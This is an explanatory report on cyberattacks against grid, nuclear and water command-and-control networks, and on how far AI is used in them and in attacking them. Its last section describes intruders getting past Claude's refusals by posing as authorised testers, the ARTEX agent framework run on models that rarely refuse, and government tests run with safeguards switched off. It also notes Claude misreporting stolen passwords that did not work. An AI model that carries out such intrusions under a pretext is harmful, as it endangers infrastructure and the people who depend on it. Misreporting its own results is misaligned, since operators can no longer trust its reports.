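# Cyber-attacks on command-and-control networks in a national crisis, and the part AI plays in them

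## What are command-and-control networks, and where is AI used in them?

A command-and-control network is the set of people, computers and links through which leaders or operators receive information and send orders. Armed forces have such networks, and so do electricity companies, railways and water utilities. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, recalls what Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, thought leaders would need in a nuclear war: awareness of the coming attack, the means to decide, and a way to get their orders carried out in real time. An operator watching a power line overheat needs much the same. An attack on the network can therefore do great harm without touching a missile or a power station, because it takes away either the picture of events or the ability to act on it. (Security specialists also use "command and control" for the channel through which a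 hacker steers machines he has broken into. That is a different thing, better called the attacker's control channel.)

Utilities and armed forces use artificial intelligence in parts of these networks, mostly to forecast and to sort sensor data, and much more rarely to issue orders. Following one measurement up the chain and one order back down shows where it is used.

### From sensor to decision and back

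At a substation, an instrument transformer scales down the current in a high-voltage line to a level that electronics can measure. A small field computer called a remote terminal unit turns the measurement into a number and sends it over a telecommunications link to the control centre, typically every few seconds. There, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects it along with thousands of other readings. The energy management system, another program, checks the readings against one another and against the physics of the network, estimates the condition of the whole grid, and works out what would happen if one more line failed. If the line is carrying too much current, or another limit is close, an alarm appears on the operator's display.

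Suppose the operator decides to switch the line out. The command goes through SCADA and back over the link to the remote terminal unit, which opens a circuit breaker. The breaker's new position is reported back along the same path, so the operator knows that the command took effect. Sensors, field computers, links, SCADA and displays together make up an industrial control system, which uses computers to monitor and operate physical equipment. The control systems for pumping stations and turbines have the same basic parts.

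Some of the equipment acts without a human operator. Protective relays cut off a short circuit within a fraction of a second, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency steady. Both have long worked by fixed rules, without AI. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, its operators balance about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, a task too large to manage by telephone.

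The readings can be ambiguous, though, so somebody has to know what they mean. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, points out that a zero in a SCADA field may mean that the sensor is offline rather than that the true value is zero.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. They have the same structure on a larger scale. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the American system into sensors, command posts, "transport" (the communications links) and "shooters" (the missiles, submarines and bombers), with more than 250 components in all. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the chain through an imagined first strike.

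Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile's plume, and some minutes later ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland track the missile itself. American procedure requires both kinds of detection, because two sensors that work by different physics are unlikely to make the same mistake. The data go to warning centres and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers convene a series of "threat conferences" over secure lines. The early conferences assess the warning. If it becomes more credible, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the defence secretary and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

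Orders travel down by a different route. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses among prepared options. The command centre then turns the choice into a short encrypted order, called an Emergency Action Message, and transmits it at once by ultra-high-frequency radio, satellite, and very-low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and two people must agree before either can act. Most of the weapons also have an electronic lock that needs a separate code.

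An electricity control room runs its full control loop continuously, so operators tend to notice faults. The warning part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also operates every day, but the part that carries launch orders has only ever been used in exercises and tests, so confidence in it depends on those.

### Three layers

These networks can be separated into three layers. Government and military networks, including NC3, carry warnings and orders. Industrial control systems run physical equipment. Both depend on the carriers: telephone and data companies, satellite operators, cloud providers, and the time signals that keep distant machines synchronized.

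Private companies own most of the carriers. Cortino and Murphy write that even the nuclear network depends on commercial as well as government infrastructure, and that some of its links are simple phone lines. Electricity companies lease circuits for their substation data, and a growing number rent computing from cloud providers. The reliability standards for North American grids were not written for cloud computing, so ERCOT has limited ability to use cloud services, which it lists among the obstacles to adopting AI. Smaller utilities face lighter rules, and Stewart and colleagues find that many have moved to the cloud quickly. The companies that depend most on outside computing are therefore probably those with the fewest staff to cope when it fails.

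Phasor measurement units sample voltage and current on the power grid many times a second and stamp each reading with the exact time, so that engineers can compare readings from places hundreds of kilometres apart. They normally take the time from GPS satellites, which are operated by the US military rather than a private company. Hays notes that these satellites also carry most of the sensors the United States uses to detect nuclear explosions. Losing the satellites would therefore harm both the grid and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though jamming the time signal would not disable the nuclear detection sensors.

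A fault among the carriers affects the other layers because neither a control room nor a headquarters can immediately replace the missing service. If the fibre to a substation is cut, the substation keeps running and its relays still protect it, but the readings at the control centre freeze and the breaker commands never arrive. Similarly, a radar whose data link fails still works, but the warning centre doesn't receive its data. A spare link helps only if it is really separate. Circuits from two companies may run through the same duct, where a single digger can cut both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several systems meant to back each other up. The carriers also depend on the power grid, since telephone exchanges and data centres need electricity. NC3 has its own hardened links because of these dependencies, although experts dispute how well those links would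 survive.

### Three kinds of loss

According to Hays, NC3 must guarantee the availability, integrity and confidentiality of its data. An attack or an accident can take away any of these, and the consequences differ considerably depending on which is lost.

Loss of availability means that information or control is missing when someone needs it. Stewart and colleagues cite the case of a Canadian electricity company that reported in 2025 that a cyberattack had disrupted its power meters. People can at least see when a screen is blank and begin to work around it.

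Loss of integrity means that information arrives but is wrong. In November 1979, a training tape put a simulated Soviet missile attack onto the live displays of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers convened a threat assessment conference but, according to Hays, did not go on to a missile attack conference. No enemy had interfered with the system, but false data from an intruder could have looked the same on the screen. An AI system that took the same data as input would also be working from false information.

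Loss of secrecy means that an outsider can read what should be private. Hays's imagined war begins this way, with intruders spending months using cyberattacks to map the weak points of NC3. The systems keep working and their readings don't change, so the victim may not notice. This is dangerous partly because an intruder who can read a system can sometimes go on to alter it or shut it down.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

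"AI in the control room" can mean a demand forecast or a machine that opens breakers. It is useful to distinguish these uses by how much happens between the software's output and the physical effect. AI may detect, giving people a finding or a forecast. It may advise, recommending an action. It may act within fixed limits, carrying out kinds of action that people have approved beforehand and can override. Or it may act alone, choosing and carrying out an action without such limits.

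AI is commonly used for **detecting**. ERCOT has deployed forecasts of how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, looking two hours, a day and a week ahead. The forecasts average several machine-learning models and add a separate one for some extreme weather. A tool to catch abnormal market prices was still in development in August 2025. ERCOT traced most such anomalies to faulty input data, and its rule-based checks could leave some undiscovered for more than six months.

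*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile-warning systems that use programmed rules to identify a launch, then pass the result to people for validation. It also describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The account of Pathfinder draws on reporting from 2021, so the system is established, but its form may have changed since then.

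Most current activity is in **advising**, where plans are also easiest to confuse with deployments. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings at two US power companies of $20 million from AI that optimises the dispatch of power and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Southern California Edison has given the engineers who run its communications network a chatbot that answers questions using the company's manuals and data. In 2025, California's grid operator was still piloting an assistant that reads outage reports and summarises their effect on the grid, according to Stewart and colleagues.

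ERCOT's review mentions language models that would suggest emergency measures to operators, such as cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, but only as a possibility. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools to support operators in real time, though funding doesn't show that control rooms are using them.

There is less public evidence that AI is used to give advice in NC3. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it "will use" AI to speed up human decisions. Hays finds that the command is exploring the idea, but finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

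AI **acts within fixed limits** in at least one documented case on the grid. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are about to fail. Stewart and colleagues present it as a successful closed loop, meaning that the software's output changes the network directly. The system reroutes power and isolates problems automatically, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. It also sends out repair crews and prompts early replacement of transformers, so it is unclear how many of the 536 depended on the automatic part. The stakes are also lower on neighbourhood lines, where a mistake cuts power to some streets, than on transmission lines, where it can affect a region. No comparable use in NC3 is on the public record. Hays describes AI that would reroute military communications around jamming or a cyberattack as a research aim.

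There is no documented deployment of AI **acting alone** in either place. Vendors advertise autonomous grid control, and researchers have trained software to balance simulated grids, but Stewart and colleagues report that the industry is still cautious about full autonomy. They put real-time autonomous control in their highest class for the consequences of someone tampering with the model or its data.

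The United States has committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use, according to a Strategic Command statement that Mishra and Reiner reproduce. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to this. Much of NC3 is secret, so an empty public record is weaker evidence here than it is for the grid. A person in the loop may also rely heavily on the software's output, so the difference between advice and action can shrink without any change of policy.

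### What a crisis changes

The network and its software may be the same on the worst day as on an ordinary one. The conditions for deciding are not.

Hays writes that a missile from another continent allows perhaps 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and one from a nearby submarine only a few. In that time, officials must confer, the president must decide, and any order must be transmitted. The Pentagon divides the work of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into five functions (monitoring, planning, deciding, directing forces and managing them). Cortino and Murphy expect these to blur together as people run short of time and try to reconcile conflicting inputs.

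Operators also have more to read in a crisis. Kroposki (2025), who directs power-systems work at a US national laboratory, shows that even ordinary weather can set off a great many control-room alarms. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, exceeding both the typical winter peak of 57 and the extreme case of 67. A military alert multiplies messages in the same way, and an important one can go unread.

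People also expect an attack in a crisis, and this changes what the same evidence means. As an invented example, suppose an odd reading is ten times as likely if an attack is under way as if some part has failed. In quiet times, an official might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and the reading should raise that to about 1 in 100. In a crisis, the official might start from 1 in 10, and the same reading would make an attack slightly more likely than not. This reasoning is sound if the starting estimate is right, but if the estimate comes from rumour or fear, the official may mistake a broken sensor for the start of a war.

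Finally, mistakes do more harm. Dismissing a real warning may leave a country unable to respond, while believing a false one may start the war that everyone feared. Unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile cannot be called back after launch. Grid operators face a milder form of this dilemma in fire weather, when they must choose between leaving a dangerous line live and cutting off the people it serves. Stewart and colleagues argue that a temporary blackout is the better error. That is less certain in a national crisis, when the line may feed a hospital or a command post.

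Whether AI eases these pressures is disputed. Hays accepts that well-designed software could make warning data clearer and so give more people more time to confer. But he also warns that faster processing can crowd out deliberation, and compares this danger to the 1988 incident in which the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The same software could have either effect, depending on whether procedures give the time saved to the people conferring or set an earlier deadline.

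Models learn from past data, and Stewart and colleagues list as a risk that the models may fail when grid conditions change. Crises are rare, so they are the conditions on which a model has the least data. The people relying on a model may also be unable to check its work. An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

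## What have attacks on these networks achieved in past crises?

Since 2015, attackers have cut power in Ukraine, disabled satellite modems across Europe and locked American water operators out of their pumps, each time during a war. Comparing such cases requires five facts about each: what the attackers hit, when they struck, how long the effect lasted, how the attack affected command, and how soon anyone assigned blame.

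### Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' screens at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened breakers at dozens of substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, but no offensive accompanied the attack. The blackout lasted between one and six hours, until crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

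Customers got their power back before the companies had repaired their control systems. The intruders had also wiped operators' computers and ruined the devices that passed commands to the substations, so the companies ran parts of their networks by hand for months. There is no public sign that the attack affected military command or the national government. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within a week. The US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, in October 2020, almost five years later.

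The second attack came on 17 December 2016, again with no accompanying military operation. It hit one high-voltage substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the capital's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. This time malicious software sent the commands to the breakers, rather than an intruder using an operator's screen. The operators regained control by manual switching. Analysts at Dragos, an American industrial security firm, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that restoring the power would damage equipment. If that attempt had succeeded, the outage could have lasted far longer, because large transformers take months to replace. Ukraine again suspected Russia early, and the American charges of 2020 also cover this attack.

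### Viasat, 2022

Early on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces were among its customers. According to the European Union, the attack came about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion. The attackers overwrote the modems' memory but left the satellite unharmed, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks.

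The damage spread well beyond Ukraine. The manufacturer Enercon lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe. The turbines kept generating because each has an on-site controller that runs it without the link. Wind and solar farms in Poland kept producing in much the same way during the attack of December 2025.

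The effect on command is harder to judge. Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the army had used the satellite service mainly as a backup to landlines. Ukrainian commanders evidently kept enough contact with their units to defend Kyiv. The European Union, Britain, the United States and other governments formally blamed Russia on 10 May 2022, 75 days after the attack, too late to inform any decision in the first hours.

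### Caracas, 3 January 2026

American forces flew into Caracas in the early hours of 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while parts of the city lost power. Space War's *What we know about the US attacks on Venezuela* (2026), an AFP report, puts the first explosions shortly before 2 a.m., after months of mounting American pressure. Accounts differ on whether hackers or weapons caused the blackout.

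Officials encouraged the view that a cyberattack caused the blackout. President Trump said that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise", and later credited a "discombobulator". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said only that Cyber Command and Space Command had been "layering" effects. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* reports that unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that hackers had cut the power, had been able to restore it within minutes, and had interfered with air-defence radar. When CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* appeared, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused the blackout.

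Evidence of physical damage is much easier to inspect. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, gives exact locations for two damaged substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar. It also reproduces a 4 January statement in which the state power company says the attack put four 69-kilovolt lines out of service and lists dozens of districts still without power. CyberScoop describes footage of a third damaged substation, at the Fuerte Tiuna military base. Grid engineers and military experts who reviewed the images told CyberScoop that the visible damage could by itself explain the outages.

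The best argument that hacking caused the blackout is based on how the power failed and returned. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, argues in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* that the lights went out at once, without the flicker of a rolling blackout. He adds that several substations were back within two hours, too soon if they had been bombed. The sudden failure is weak evidence, because protective relays would cut the power just as abruptly after a bullet or a bomb. The quick recovery is stronger evidence, but operators can sometimes supply a district through another line when its usual substation has been destroyed. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer whose team works in the country, told CyberScoop that power returned within minutes in very few places.

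A third possibility is a graphite bomb, which uses conductive fibres to short-circuit electrical equipment without necessarily destroying it. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists it among the tools of the raid.

| What witnesses or officials reported | Could hacking explain it? | Could physical attack explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lights went out without flickering | Yes | Yes, through the protective relays |
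| Power returned within minutes in a few places | Yes, easily | Only where operators could quickly use another line |
| Power returned within about two hours | Yes | Yes, by rerouting or light repairs |
| Some districts near the base stayed dark for up to 36 hours | Only if it also did lasting damage | Yes |
| Air-defence radars stopped working properly | Yes | Yes, and so could jamming |

Weapons are therefore enough to explain most of the blackout, and the long outages are hard to explain without them. Hacking may also have briefly cut power in chosen districts just before the strikes, which would fit the anonymous officials' account, but nobody has published technical evidence of it. An executive at Dragos told Axios that the Venezuelan power company may not have the data needed to settle the matter.

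The blackout's effect on Venezuelan command is also unclear, since no public account shows what the defenders could see or whom they could reach that night. RUSI argues that the raid depended on disabling air defences, which the Americans could have done by jamming or bombing, with or without a blackout. There is stronger evidence that cyber operations helped with the spying beforehand. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as saying that cyber operations built the intelligence picture that allowed troops to find Maduro within four minutes of landing.

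Responsibility was clear within a day because the attackers had arrived in helicopters and their president had claimed credit. It was much less clear who was behind a cyberattack a few weeks earlier, in December 2025, which took down the website of Venezuela's state oil company and reportedly halted cargo deliveries. The company blamed Washington, but RUSI notes that independent researchers have not confirmed this.

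### The Iran war, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials again gave cyber operations an opening role. General Caine told reporters on 2 March that Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers" against Iran's communications and sensor networks. The Record quotes him as saying this left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively".

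That is the boldest official claim in any of these cases, and outsiders cannot check it. Caine did not say what Cyber Command had done, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, or how long any network was down. Bombs were also falling on the same kind of target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including command centres. Iran's command was still working well enough to strike back at American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, though its response may have been less effective than it would otherwise have been.

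RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that Israel already had access to Iranian security and traffic cameras before the strike that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It also reports that disruption of the mobile phone towers near the compound kept his bodyguards from receiving a warning during the operation. If this is right, the attackers cut one link for a short time, when a message would have mattered. But the commentary dates from the first week of the war and cautions that such early reporting is speculative. It doesn't say whether hacking, jamming or something else disrupted the towers.

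Iran's own cyberattacks have been numerous but have achieved much less. Israel's cyber chief said in an interview that attacks had risen from about 1,600 in June 2025 to 4,800 (The News International, *Israel accuses Iran of 'intensifying' cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive*, 2026). These figures don't measure damage. The United Arab Emirates' cybersecurity chief described Iranian attempts to erase systems with wipers, malicious software that destroys data (Al Shouk, *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict*, 2026).

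The best-documented attacks in this war hit American water systems in late July, five months after it began. They targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. Intruders locked operators out, and the effects included lost pressure and flooding. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added that some places had told residents to boil their water and that some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

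CISA later counted more than 100 targeted water systems in July but judged that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Minnesota had the most, with 36 in the tally in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). Local operators lost sight and control of some of their equipment, while national and military command continued as before. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, credits the quick switch to manual control and backup water with preventing severe harm.

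On 7 April, American agencies officially linked an earlier campaign against water systems to Iranian-affiliated hackers, in an advisory announced by EPA (2026). CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility for the July campaign. By 10 August, American intelligence agencies were confident that the Guards were behind the July campaign, but the government had not formally attributed it and Trump had said he did not think Iran was the culprit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

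In November the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026), linked Iran's turn toward physically harmful attacks partly to a better grasp of AI. The July attacks only weakly support that link. According to CSIS, they used basic methods, which worked because utilities had left equipment on the open internet, some of it with default passwords.

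### Access placed in advance

Hackers can rarely break into a control network at short notice. Those who attacked the Ukrainian companies in December 2015 had entered the companies' office networks months earlier. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told CyberScoop he estimated that finding cyber targets for the Caracas operation took months, while planning the physical strikes took only days. A government that wants to be able to launch such an attack in a crisis therefore has to gain access in peacetime, a practice called pre-positioning.

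The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, the name Microsoft gave in May 2023 to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had entered infrastructure networks in the United States and on Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases. In February 2024, American agencies said that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. They judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a major crisis or conflict. One reason for this judgement was that many of the victims held little worth stealing. China denies involvement, and nobody has publicly linked the group to a power or water outage.

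Spying is a poor explanation for years spent inside a small utility, so the agencies have a good argument that someone wanted the ability to disrupt these systems. Using that ability would take a separate decision, which political leaders may never make. They may want it as a deterrent, as a bargaining counter, or for a war they hope to avoid. In other cases even the purpose is uncertain, because the same access often lets an intruder either map a network or damage it. RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States was inside Venezuelan networks before the raid, but cannot say whether it used that access for anything beyond spying.

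The United States reportedly does the same to its rivals. GZERO Media (2019) discussed a *New York Times* report that American officials had placed potentially crippling software in Russia's power grid, and compared this to mining a harbour. No blackout in Russia is publicly known to have followed in the seven years since, even after the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian official who took that access as proof of a coming attack would have been wrong.

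Intruders can also use their access for an attack even if they didn't gain it as part of a careful plan. CSIS traces some of the access that Iranian hackers used to January 2025, more than a year before the war, but describes the July attacks as opportunistic, aimed at whatever was poorly defended. Defenders therefore can't tell what an intruder will do from how old the intrusion is or how patient the intruder has been.

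### Paralysis or support?

Some people think this record shows that a cyberattack can paralyse a state at a decisive moment, while others think the effects are short, hard to time and secondary to military force.

No publicly known attack on these networks has paralysed a state. Ukraine's government kept working through both blackouts and the loss of Viasat, and Iran kept fighting after attacks that Caine said had blinded its networks. The Americans achieved their aim in Venezuela, but they also used about 150 aircraft and special forces, and the country's power grid was already badly decayed. The defenders' collapse is therefore poor evidence of what hacking could do alone, or to a better-prepared state.

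The evidence fits the sceptical view better, though each part of that view needs qualifying. Most of the effects were short, lasting about an hour in Kyiv and at most six hours in the 2015 blackout. But Viasat's customers waited weeks because the attackers had ruined equipment that had to be replaced. The failed attack on the relays in 2016 suggests that a long blackout is also possible if attackers can damage machinery as well as switch it off.

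Timing a cyber-attack seems to be difficult mainly for the side that doesn't choose when the war starts. The attack on Viasat came within about an hour of the invasion, and American cyber operations opened the Iran campaign. Iran was responding to a war it hadn't started, and its hackers attacked whatever targets they could find. RUSI asks whether cyber operations matter most at the start of a campaign, when conditions are easier to control, and the cases so far mostly fit that pattern.

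The claim that cyber-attacks are secondary to force is the best supported of the three. In Caracas and Iran, cyber operations helped soldiers and pilots find targets and perhaps surprise them. No military force accompanied the cyber-attacks behind the two Ukrainian blackouts, and neither blackout brought a visible military or political gain. RUSI points out that once a military operation is under way, bombing infrastructure is more certain to work than hacking it.

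This evidence has a bias that is difficult to correct, because governments hide both their successful and their failed operations, and the victims may not know why a radar failed. There is also no publicly known case of a serious attack on a major power's nuclear command network. The 2016 outage near Kyiv was a nuisance for the city, but an outage of that length in a missile-warning network would last longer than the entire time Hays allows between warning and impact.

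## How much of such an attack can AI carry out?

The attackers behind the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 spent months preparing it. The early part of such work is getting into an organisation's network and taking over its accounts. AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools, can now do this in hours. The later part is finding the equipment that matters and making it do harm at a chosen moment. There is very little evidence of AI doing that in the incidents made public so far.

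### From one campaign to a common tool

The first well-documented case was espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The intruders had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making decisions at perhaps four to six points per campaign. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The percentage can overstate AI's role because it counts steps without weighting them by difficulty, so choosing the target counts as only one step.

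By the summer of 2026 attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), came out in July. Attackers had been using it since at least August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Their victims included organisations in energy, telecommunications, defence and government.

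ARTEX is a planner that relies on an outside AI model for its reasoning. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) explains that once the operator of such a framework sets a goal, the software plans how to reach it, uses hacking tools to carry out the plan, and adjusts the plan according to what it finds. It can do this to many organisations at once. According to the FBI, attackers mostly connect ARTEX to Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, which are cheap and rarely refuse a request presented as penetration testing.

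The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the control pages used to run the program, exposed on the open internet. The Hacker News reports a later count of 8,427 consoles seen between 1 June and 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The later count is a total for almost six months, so comparing it with the first doesn't show how fast use grew. Researchers and hired testers also run consoles, and both counts miss consoles behind firewalls, so neither shows how many attackers use ARTEX.

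On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means AI, not machines that outthink people. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order told federal agencies to use the phrase. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers.

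CISA had been a little more specific a few days earlier, on 1 December, when it confirmed in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. It gave no total and did not separate attempts from break-ins. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The alert is good evidence that attackers use these tools against government and infrastructure, but it does not show how often they succeed.

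British officials see the same trend. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CISA likewise found that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques. Earlier in November, British officials had said that AI was uncovering software flaws rapidly but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two British statements are compatible if attackers have so far used AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses sooner.

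A series of outages in the United States began in the same week as the FBI's first alert, affecting Microsoft's office software, air traffic and several banks. As of 17 November, no evidence had linked any of them to ARTEX, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026).

### What the agents did, and what people did

People chose the targets, set the goals and supervised the runs in both the campaign that Anthropic described and the ARTEX campaigns documented since. However, the FBI notes that ARTEX needs little attention once it has a goal.

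Agents save the most labour in reconnaissance, the search for a way in. The FBI describes agents testing what a stolen cloud credential allowed its holder to do, with each check taking less than a second. It also found ARTEX especially good at finding weaknesses in neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody had shut down. Human teams with limited time tend to skip these, but an agent can try them all with little effort.

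The attackers used ordinary methods to get in, exploiting known types of website flaw, leaked passwords and organisations' trust in their suppliers. In one case, a threat group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX after compromising a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. In several of its attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

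The wider reach of that operation is less certain than it first appeared. The FBI's alert originally said that the compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version that Hays Post, a local news site, published six days later in *FBI warning* (2026) gives the same number but refers to "attempted sign-ins". Microsoft's account also refers to attempts.

The FBI reports that, once inside, agents listed more than 110,000 entries in Windows network directories, which record an organisation's accounts and machines, and looked for computers without a particular security product. They then tried to move on to the servers that control such a network. ARTEX had automated this attempt, but ordinary security software blocked it.

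Data theft is the last phase that the FBI lists as automated. Attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In October, a China-based group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. According to The Hacker News, the group planted malicious software at nine of them.

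### What the tests add

AI has done much more in laboratory tests than in these incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of networks where researchers can safely test attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from a much harder range.

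Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a route in, so an attacker has no guarantee that a solution exists, as with a real network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to the Russian news report *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

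This is a large change in a short time. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer work. An agent that spends five hours breaking into a hardened network has to recover from many errors. The NCSC responded to the result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

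It is still a result under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Its success rate also leaves out runs that did not finish. And security controls, however strong, are a different obstacle from a team of people who notice an intruder and start cutting him off. (Tests that pit AI attackers against AI defenders are a separate subject.)

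The safeguards probably explain much of the gap between the results in Zero Energy and the attacks the NCSC sees. Most ARTEX users run cheap models that anyone can obtain, while AISI tested some of the strongest models with their restrictions removed. If freely available models reach the same level, the NCSC's finding that attackers are using nothing new will be much less reassuring, because an agent that finds its own way through a hardened network can succeed even when the victim has taken basic precautions.

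### From an office network to a circuit breaker

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated enterprise network. Such networks hold email, files and staff accounts. Breakers and pumps are usually on a separate control network, with few connections between the two. An intruder who controls every office account still has to reach the control network, and then needs information that has little to do with computers: which of several hundred breakers feeds the command post, whether another line will pick up the load if that breaker opens, what the operator will see, and how soon a crew can reach the site.

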